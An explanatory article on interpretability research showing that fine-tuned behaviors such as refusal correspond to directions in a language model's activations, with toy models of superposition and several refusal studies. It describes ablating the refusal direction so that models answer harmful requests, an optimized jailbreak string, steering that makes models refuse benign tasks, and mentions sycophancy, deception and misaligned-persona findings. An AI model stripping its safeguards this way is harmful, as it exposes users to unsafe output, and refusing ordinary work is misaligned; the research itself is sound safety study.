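# Fine-tuned behaviors as single directions in a language model's activations

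## Directions, superposition and what makes a behavior easy to find

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it further to work as an assistant (post-training). Post-training instils or strengthens habits that users notice, such as declining certain requests, keeping to a certain tone and sometimes flattering the user. Several of these habits depend on a surprisingly small part of the network's internal activity. In each of 13 open chat models, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*) found a single direction in the model's internal numbers that switches refusal on and off. Other researchers have reported directions for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear,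 and for a broadly misaligned character that some models adopt after training on narrowly harmful data.

Findings that a fine-tuned behavior corresponds to a single direction seem at odds with a common view of how models store what they learn in pretraining. On that view, a model represents far more properties of text than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A behavior that stands out as one clean direction might overlap less with other directions, perhaps because the model learned it late. It might also stand out because it reuses a direction from pretraining, because post-training changed the weights very little, because the training data was narrow, or because the researchers' search method was almost certain to find it.

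### Activations, features and directions

Almost all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, typically several thousand entries long. The list starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector. Each layer takes the list as input and adds to it twice, first with an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with a small feed-forward network called an MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Because layers add to the list rather than overwrite it, each layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the list's values at a given layer and token.

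An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length 1 in that space. The projection of an activation x on a direction r, written x·r, is a number that measures how far x extends along r. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hypothesis that each feature, such as being written in French, has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by its strength. Under this hypothesis, the projection on a feature's direction indicates how strongly the feature is present. One reason the paper gives for the hypothesis is that most of a network's computation is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. Work on word embeddings had already shown this pattern, since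 the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen".

The hypothesis does not hold for everything a model represents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites quantities that vary along curves in activation space and concepts that take up several dimensions. A claim that one direction controls one behavior requires only that some features are linear.

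The individual entries of the residual stream are no more special than any other directions, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different entries. Superposition therefore means overlap between the directions of features, whatever the individual entries look like. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles in a two-dimensional space, rotated by 45 degrees so that both entries respond to both features. The two directions still do not overlap, and rotating them back makes each entry respond to only one feature.

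### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The simplest way to obtain a direction for a behavior is to average the model's activations on examples that show the behavior and subtract the average on examples that do not. This is called the difference in means. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and computed a difference at every layer for each of the template tokens that separate the user's instruction from the model's reply. From this large set of candidates, they picked the direction that, on 32 further instructions of each kind, best bypassed refusal when removed and induced refusal when added, with little other change in the model.

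Two operations test such a direction. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

x → x + a·r

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

x → x − (x·r) r

In two dimensions, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). The projection x·r is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with a = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0, and leaves the part of x at right angles to r unchanged. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), the experimenter chooses the strength a, whereas Arditi and colleagues added the difference vector at its natural length, which moves the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful prompts. They added the vector at only one layer but ablated the direction at every layer and every token, so that later layers could not restore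 the component.

Ablating an activation's component along r does not necessarily make the activation neutral. If ordinary text has an average projection of 7 onto r, for example, setting the projection to 0 is a large change. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. The difference in means has another weakness, which is that it captures everything that differs between the two groups of examples. If the harmful prompts are also shorter or mention weapons more often, the vector will partly represent length or weapons.

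### Sparse autoencoders

Computing a difference in means requires choosing a behavior and collecting examples of it first, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained on unlabeled activations. An SAE is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry, or latent, by applying a linear function and then a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to 0. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents, and this penalty keeps most of the strengths at 0.

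In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that had already gone through post-training. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The latents included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, as well as ones for sycophancy and deception that changed the model's output when the researchers turned them up. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never became active over 10 million tokens, so its larger size did not translate fully into coverage.

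### Post-training, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Models can learn behaviors in post-training through several kinds of training, which developers combine differently. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many models then go through preference training, in which people or another model compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which receive reward scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Among the model families that Arditi and colleagues studied, Qwen and Yi learned their safety behavior through fine-tuning, while Gemma and Llama learned theirs through preference optimization.

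Researchers who want to study a behavior often fine-tune a model themselves, either with full fine-tuning, which may change every weight, or with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction BA to selected matrices, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 32 adjusts 262,144 and one of rank 1 adjusts 8,192.

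With rank 1, B is a single column, so the correction to the matrix's output is always that column multiplied by a number that depends on the input. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, this training amounts to learning a steering vector and a rule for how strongly to apply it. A single direction found in a model after rank-1 training is therefore partly a product of the training method. Full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the correction to one direction, although it could still produce a change that is nearly as simple.

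### Superposition in a toy model

The case for superposition in language models starts with the number of features they must represent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* that a model must learn vectors for 32,000 to 256,000 different tokens, along with millions of abstract concepts, in a space of only a few thousand dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another. If each of millions of features has its own direction, some of those directions must overlap.

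Elhage and colleagues studied when a network accepts such overlap in a model small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each feature is 0 most of the time and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the input into a list of m numbers, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx

Each column of W is the direction that one feature receives in the compressed space. The same matrix, turned on its side, expands h back to n outputs, with a bias b and a ReLU at the end:

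x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimizes the squared error between input and output, with each feature's error weighted by its importance I:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Giving a feature a full-length column in W lowers the loss, because the network can then reproduce that feature. But the loss rises with the squared overlap of every pair of columns, because a feature that is present then leaks into the output of one that is absent. Without the ReLU, this leakage always outweighs the gain from extra features, so the network stores only the m most important ones. The ReLU turns negative leakage into 0, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive leakage too.

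How a network stores features depends on how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues studied a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always active, the five most important each had their own dimension and the other fifteen were not stored. As the features became rarer, the network began to store them in pairs with opposite directions, starting with the less important ones, and at the rarest settings all the features shared dimensions. A smaller experiment used five equally important features in two dimensions and varied the frequency of only one. When each feature was active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. When one became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped storing it and arranged the other four in two pairs of opposites.

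In larger toy models, frequent features also tend to overlap less with their neighbors when space is crowded, but they don't necessarily get a dimension to themselves. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained networks with 10,000 features and found that narrow networks leave out many features, even when all are equally frequent, and that every feature gets a direction only above a certain width. When the frequencies differ, the more frequent features are represented first and occupy more space. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the strongly represented features, which are mostly the frequent ones, lie nearly at right angles, while the weakly represented ones can overlap a great deal. But the strongly represented features still far outnumber the dimensions.

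All of these networks train on one fixed distribution of features, whereas post-training changes the distribution partway. The networks therefore support only by analogy the argument that a behavior used in most post-training examples should end up isolated. When a feature is learned is also distinct from how often it occurs. Chen and colleagues found in a toy model with 1,024 features that a network with room for all of them learns them one after another in order of frequency, while a network forced into superposition learns them roughly in parallel.

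### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is simple enough to compute by hand for two equally important features and a single dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when it is active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

One option is to store the two features as opposites, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The network decodes a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. The output is exact unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case, call the larger value u and the smaller v. The network outputs u − v and 0 instead of u and v, so each output is off by v and the total squared error is 2v². For two such random values, v² averages 1/6, so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6, or p²/3.

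The other option is to give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the second, p/2. The first feature then has no error, and the second has a mean squared error equal to its variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing wins when p²/3 is smaller than p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p is below 4/7. The gap at low frequencies is very wide:

| Probability p that a feature is active | Loss when the features share | Loss when one feature keeps the dimension |
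|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.0975 |

At p = 0.01 sharing costs about 99 times less. At p = 0.9 it costs nearly three times more.

The exact threshold depends on the details. Shi and colleagues analyze a version where features are either on or off and a network that drops a feature always guesses 0 for it. Sharing is better in that version when p is below 1/2. They also show that the result depends heavily on the nonlinearity, because a purely linear readout of h recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe, meaning a linear classifier or predictor fitted to activations, can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

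How often two features occur together matters, as well as how often each occurs. Sharing an axis causes loss only when both features are active, so two features that never occur together can be stored as opposites without loss, however frequent each one is. Elhage and colleagues observed that, during training, features that exclude each other end up pointing in opposite directions, while features that tend to occur together end up at right angles where there is room. Refusing a request and complying with it mostly exclude each other, so a network could keep both on one axis even if one or the other occurred in every reply.

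### A shared direction is still one direction

In the shared solution above, each feature has a definite direction, +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Features in superposition still have directions, but those directions are not all orthogonal to each other. Finding a single direction for a behavior, and even controlling the behavior with it, is therefore no evidence that the behavior is represented without superposition.

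Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√4096, or 1/64. Suppose a model assigns its features random directions like these, and 100 features are active with strength 1 when someone measures the projection onto another feature's direction. Each active feature contributes about 1/64, with a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number and is typically √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16. The noise formula of Guo and colleagues gives the same value when features far outnumber dimensions. A feature present with strength 1 has a signal more than six times as large as this noise. With 300 active features, roughly the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues reported for an average token in their dictionaries, the noise would be 0.27, and the feature would still be easy to read.

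Interventions on the direction also work. Ablating it lowers the strength of any other feature, measured along that feature's own direction, by the square of the overlap, or 1 part in 4,096. Steering with strength a shifts the reading of every other feature by about a/64, which becomes disruptive only when a is large. In a model with a million features of equal length in these 4,096 dimensions, each feature has about 1/245 of a dimension to itself. An experimenter would still see the behavior switch off while the model's other abilities remained nearly intact, and might well conclude that the behavior had a whole dimension to itself.

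The difference in means finds such a direction easily. Suppose the behavior's feature has strength 1 in one group of examples and 0 in the other, and the 100 or so other active features vary at random from example to example. With 128 examples in each group, the computed vector overlaps the true direction by about 0.62, roughly 40 times what would be expected by chance. With 10,000 examples in each group, the overlap is 0.99. Real features are neither random nor independent, so these figures are only rough estimates, but they show that a labeled contrast can isolate one feature even when a great many share the same space.

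### Control, salience, isolation and discoverability

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, from its presence in the activations to a complete account of its role in the computation, and they insist that evidence for a claim at one level does not settle claims at another. Four properties of behaviors learned in post-training need to be distinguished in the same way.

A direction controls a behavior if steering along it produces the behavior and ablating it suppresses the behavior. Both tests are needed because a strong enough push along a direction may produce the behavior by a route the model seldom uses, in which case ablating the direction changes little. A successful probe is even weaker evidence, since information can be readable without having any effect. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that suitable one-layer networks with random weights already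 make every "A and B" combination of their inputs readable by a linear map, even though they were never trained to compute those combinations.

Salience is the size of a direction's contribution to the activations relative to that of other features. The length of a difference-in-means vector, before rescaling to 1, is a first measure of salience. In the example with 100 active features of strength 1, one more feature of strength 1 would supply about 1% of the activation's squared length. At strength 10, it would supply half. If its strength also varied from text to text, even a simple method like principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, would tend to find it. Its overlap with other directions would still be 1/64, as before.

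For isolation, the degree to which a direction keeps clear of the directions of other features, Elhage and colleagues supply an exact measure, which they call feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's column, Ŵᵢ is the same column scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including the feature itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each member of a pair of opposites scores 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon scores 2/5. One can read the columns off the toy model's weights, but nobody has the full list of a language model's features, which the formula requires. SAE dictionaries are an incomplete substitute, and a direction can look isolated merely because the dictionary lacks its neighbors. This is the hardest of the four properties to measure, and any claim about resistance to superposition depends on it.

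A behavior is discoverable if someone who did not know about it in advance could find its direction. A difference in means between refused and answered prompts cannot demonstrate this, because labeling the prompts requires already knowing about the behavior. SAEs can, at least in principle, and so can comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Frequency affects SAEs as well as the model they are trained on. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before a latent for it appears. A behavior may therefore be missing from a dictionary only because the dictionary is small or because its training text seldom elicits the behavior. A latent that does appear also needs checking. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that split one feature across several latents, and others whose directions had barely moved from their random starting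 points yet scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

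## Refusal: one direction that controls it and several that shape it

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with crimes, weapons or abuse. The models usually refuse in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", which makes refusals easy to count. This is one reason refusal became the best-studied post-trained behavior with its own direction. Arditi and colleagues started the discussion, and later experiments have mostly confirmed that the direction they found controls refusal of harmful requests. Researchers have also found other directions that control it, and differences between kinds of refusal that a single direction does not capture.

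### One direction in each of 13 models

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues took the difference-in-means vector that performed best in their selection step and tested it on new prompts.

To test whether removing the direction prevents refusal, they ablated it while the models answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. One automatic check searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. Because a reply without those phrases can still be gibberish or harmless, a second check used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize harmful content. The unmodified models refused nearly all the requests. With the direction ablated, they refused much less often and produced unsafe answers.

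In the opposite test, the researchers added the vector while the models worked on 100 everyday tasks from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The models refused tasks they would normally do. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Ablating the refusal direction changed little besides refusal. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 instead of 79.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 90.8 instead of 91.2 on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Scores fell more on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. The largest model of each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 points there, perhaps because the questions come close to subjects that models decline to discuss. The small side effects are weak evidence that the direction is isolated from other features, since they would also be small under heavy superposition.

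Researchers also measured the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B without changing the model's activations. The activations on 128 harmful instructions pointed strongly along the direction, even when the researchers appended a random string. When they instead appended a string optimized to defeat refusal, the activations pointed along it only about as much as they did on harmless instructions. The test covers only one model and one such string, but it links the direction to refusal in the model's ordinary operation.

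### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests without it, and sufficient because adding it makes them refuse requests they would otherwise answer. Neither property makes the direction unique. Two switches wired in series are each necessary to light a lamp, and two wired in parallel are each sufficient. A model might likewise have several directions that are each necessary, sufficient, or both.

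The method could not have found more than one direction, because subtracting one average from another gives a single vector. Suppose that requests about weapons shift a model's activations by (1, 0), that requests about fraud shift them by (0, 1), and that the model refuses whenever either number exceeds 0.6. If the sample contains equal numbers of both requests, the difference in means points along r = (0.71, 0.71), although no request shifts the activations that way. Ablating r turns the weapons shift into (0.5, −0.5) and the fraud shift into (−0.5, 0.5), so the model refuses neither. Steering a harmless prompt along r with strength 1 gives (0.71, 0.71), so the model refuses. The direction r therefore passes both the ablation and steering tests, even though the model has two separate triggers for refusal.

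Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to extract such a direction. They call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, but leave open what it represents, which might be harm or danger rather than refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. They may lack a capability, or the user may have asked an incomplete question or one about the model's childhood. To compare such cases, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, assembled 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks. Six sets concern safety, content rules or professional advice, two concern missing capabilities, and two concern questions that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. The last contains harmless prompts that look dangerous and that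 models sometimes refuse by mistake. For each set, they computed the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma, the similarity between two of the resulting directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, though several pairs were close to 0. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to those for missing capabilities or unclear questions.

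Whether a cosine of 0.5 counts as similar depends on the comparison. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) points out that in 3,584 dimensions, two directions chosen independently are usually nearly at right angles. Their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.017. A cosine of 0.5 is about 30 times that, so the refusal directions are very similar by this comparison.

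Part of that similarity may come from the method, however, because ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of benign prompts. If the averages of three unrelated prompt sets deviate from a common center by vectors a, b and c, which are equal in length and at right angles to one another, then a − c and b − c have a cosine of exactly 0.5, because both contain −c. The cosines alone therefore don't show how much the different refusals share.

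Interventions give more direct evidence. Joad and colleagues built a test set of 200 prompts, half of which deserved a refusal, and chose them so that the unmodified model refused half of each kind. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on the prompts that deserved a refusal and 93–100% on the benign ones. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way, but steering Qwen along the direction for incomplete questions left the two rates at 50% and 47%, about where they had started.

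At such strengths, nearly every prompt ends in a refusal, which hides differences between the directions. With weaker steering, the directions for non-safety refusals took effect slightly more gradually. The directions differed most clearly in the wording of the refusals. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced responses emphasizing that the model is not human, while the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from safety prompts produced warnings about harm or illegality.

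Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After the researchers removed the safety direction, refusals of safety-related prompts fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts about missing capabilities, unclear questions and human traits. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction. A second test, which complicates this conclusion, measured how many refusals in a pooled set of prompts disappeared when the researchers ablated a direction derived from one kind of prompt or from a mixture of all 11.

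| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless prompts refused by mistake | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The low figures for the core safety direction are hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the other test. The mix of refusals in the pool could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a value as low as 1.8%. The estimate of 30% to 50% is therefore rough.

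The mixed direction's success is easier to explain. If 11 directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, ablating one of them lowers the reading along any other by 25%. Ablating their average lowers the reading along all of them by about 55%, because averaging keeps what the directions share and dilutes what is particular to each.

Joad and colleagues used public sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama to find out what the shared part consists of. For each kind of refusal, they picked the ten latents that were active much more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering with the average direction of those ten latents increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, while randomly chosen latents had a much weaker and less regular effect. A small core of latents ranked high across the 11 sets, but many others ranked high in only one or a few and matched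 a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers.

On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of core latents and specialized ones. The meaning of the core latents is less certain. When the researchers used a language model to label them, it gave several a label about harm in one benchmark and a label about missing capabilities in another.

### Cones of refusal directions

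Even for harmful requests alone, directions other than the difference in means can also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions by gradient descent, starting with a random vector and adjusting it in small steps toward three goals: ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

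In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these optimized directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had fewer side effects. Ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 2B's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the optimized direction. Ablating the difference in means therefore removes more than is needed to control refusal, as one would expect if the two groups of prompts also differ in other ways.

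Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of such directions. They took several vectors at right angles to one another, b₁ to bₙ, and considered every combination of them with weights that are zero or positive:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

These combinations form a cone. With two vectors, its directions lie on the quarter circle between b₁ and b₂. The definition excludes negative weights because they would make a vector point away from refusal. Training adjusted the vectors until directions sampled throughout the cone passed both the ablation test and the addition test. The search found cones of several dimensions, each containing infinitely many refusal directions.

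The directions in a cone could all feed into the same later computation, so a cone alone does not imply several mechanisms. Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent either, because removing b₁ in an early layer can change how strongly later layers write b₂. The researchers therefore imposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which means that ablating either direction must leave the presence of the other unchanged throughout the network. They found several refusal directions that meet this condition, which is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than low cosine similarity.

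An optimizer may still find directions that a model seldom uses. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, mentioned for its point about chance overlap, illustrates the problem. Its method learns to rotate activations without using the difference in means. The learned rotations controlled refusal and moved the activations far from the standard refusal direction, but the paper does not conclude that one direction is insufficient. Establishing that would require forcing the rotation toward the standard direction and measuring how much control is lost.

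### How many directions control requires

A model can have many usable directions for refusal even if each one is enough on its own. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it.

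They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted each set in three ways: by principal component analysis, by a related matrix decomposition that keeps the average shift, and by clustering the examples. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, and adding more helped little. The three methods produced different directions that worked about equally well, which agrees with the finding that refusal directions form cones.

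However, directions derived from harmful and harmless prompts did not fully control refusal when a prompt told the model to refuse everything, even harmless questions. Wang and colleagues also derived directions specifically for this instructed refusal by contrasting refusals with helpful replies to the same harmless questions, but even five of these directions did not control it reliably.

Despite that failure, instructed refusal may still occupy five or fewer dimensions. The researchers recorded these activations at the end of a finished reply, whereas the safety directions came from prompts that the model had not yet answered. Activations at the end of a reply may reflect the text just written more than the computation that led to it. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions also began to make the answers incoherent, which limits what we can conclude from the larger sets. At a minimum,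 the one-dimensional result for harmful requests does not apply to every situation in which a model declines.

### Harmfulness, ignorance and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful prompts and accept harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) separates the two properties by comparing activations at different tokens. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the end of the template text that follows it cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings sometimes differ because models refuse some harmless prompts and accept some harmful ones.

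Refusal also depends on the template text. Without it, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen 2 7B, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B. The input still contained the whole request, so harmful content does not always lead to a refusal.

Steering along the harmfulness direction can also make a model refuse, so an ordinary steering test does not distinguish it from the refusal direction. The researchers therefore designed a task they call reply inversion, where steering along the two directions has opposite effects, which is causal evidence that they are distinct. Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from the template tokens, where refusal is the clearer signal, but grouped their prompts by harmfulness, so their direction may well contain some of both.

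If the direction represented only harm, it should have little to do with refusals for other reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts that the model should decline because it cannot know the answer. The study used 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. Each group has two prompts that the model should decline, such as one asking for the phone number of a person who does not exist and one asking for the private number of a real person. Each of these is paired with a prompt on the same topic, with nearly the same wording, that the model can properly answer.

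The researchers examined Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They computed a direction for each kind by subtracting the average activation on the paired answerable prompts from the average on the refused prompts. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Each kind had its own control prompts, so this result is less vulnerable to the problem of a shared pool of benign prompts than the cosines Joad and colleagues reported.

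Son and colleagues also report that each of the two directions has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line midway between them. These projections give no information beyond the cosines, because the angle between two directions determines their projections on that line. Even two directions at right angles would each have a projection of 0.71.

A linear probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge probe may have learned a cue such as invented names, which identifies unanswerable questions almost perfectly but does not help identify dangerous ones.

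The two kinds of refusal diverged most in the last layers. The researchers found that the shared direction makes words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Steering along either full direction generally raised refusal rates on the answerable control prompts, by a lot in the further-trained Llama and a little in the further-trained Gemma. In one example with matched prompts, steering along only the part specific to one kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave.

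Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and later specifies the grounds. The model may still compute the reason earlier, since information about harm is already present at the end of the user's instruction, before the template text where the refusal signal is strongest. The late differences may mainly concern how the model will word a refusal that earlier layers have already determined.

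The shared part of refusal therefore covers more than harm. But this comparison includes only clear cases, because the researchers kept only groups in which all six models refused both target prompts and answered both controls. Borderline requests might depend on the two signals differently.

### Training on varied refusal openings

Safety refusal may be simple partly because of its training examples. If nearly all of the refusals begin with the same words, every example teaches the model to make a similar change. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, investigated this idea in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations.

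The argument starts with the first token of the reply. Suppose the model has produced the last-layer activation h, and the training example calls for the token r next. The standard training loss has the gradient

g = Wp − wᵣ

with respect to h. Here wᵣ is the output vector of token r, p is the list of probabilities that the model currently gives to all tokens, and Wp is the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by those probabilities. A training step tends to move the activation against the gradient, and so toward wᵣ. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes toward the same vector. If refusals start with 16 different tokens, the examples push toward 16 different vectors.

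Labunets measures how concentrated the resulting activations are with a quantity called the stable rank. Each row of a matrix M holds the activation on one harmful prompt minus the average activation on benign prompts. The stable rank is

sr(M) = ‖M‖F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of the squares of all entries. The denominator is the most that any single direction can contribute to that sum. A stable rank of 1 means all the rows lie along one line.

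If each of four prompts shifts the activation by (3, 0), the sum of squares is 36 and one direction accounts for all of it, so the stable rank is 36/36 = 1. If two prompts give (3, 0) and two give (0, 3), the best single direction accounts for only 18, so the stable rank is 36/18 = 2. With three prompts at (3, 0) and one at (0, 3), it is 36/27, or about 1.33. The ordinary rank would be 2 in both of the last two cases, because it counts every dimension equally, however much of the sum each accounts for.

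Stable rank can also measure the variety of opening tokens in the training data. If each example is a row with a 1 in its first token's column and 0s elsewhere, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1.25 for a dataset in which 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 16 for one with 16 equally common openings. The training data sets an upper limit on variety at the output, although the model's own predictions and earlier layers can change how much of that variety reaches the activations.

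In the unmodified model, the stable rank of the refusal activations was only about 1 to 3 across seven sets of 60 prompts. Labunets took a single small training step on each prompt and measured how the activations moved. Steps toward a refusal moved them, on average, in the refusal direction at a middle layer, while steps toward a compliant answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. The main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. The match is substantial but incomplete, so the first token appears to explain part of the direction.

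In the fine-tuning experiment, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with five sets of refusals. The sets used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, in equal proportions, and he trained a separate copy of the model on each. Because the questions stayed the same, their subject matter could not explain differences between the copies. To compare the copies at similar levels of refusal, he took the earliest saved version of each that refused at least 60% of the questions, computed its difference in means at layer 8, and ablated that direction.

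When the openings were more varied, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and ablation reduced refusal less. The largest drop in the refusal rate at any point in training was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with 16. In an experiment without fine-tuning, Labunets selected groups of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals had increasingly varied openings. Across these groups, the stable rank also rose and ablation became somewhat less effective.

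Ablation removed less refusal in the varied copies, but it still removed some. The test used only one vector, and several together might remove more. The direction was also tested on the same prompts it came from, so the experiment does not show how well it would transfer to new ones.

The model was small and had already gone through ordinary refusal training, so the new refusals could build on directions it already had. The fine-tuning used one example at a time and no preference training. In the copies with 8 and 16 openings, ablation had its largest effect in a narrow window of training and became less effective afterward.

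Stable rank measures how refusal activations spread across prompts, whereas isolation concerns how much they overlap with the directions of other features. Refusal activations could overlap with thousands of unrelated features or with none, whether they lie along a single line or spread over several dimensions. The experiment does suggest that refusal looks one-dimensional partly because the training data is uniform. A model that learned to refuse in many different ways might not show such a clean direction, even if it learned them just as late.

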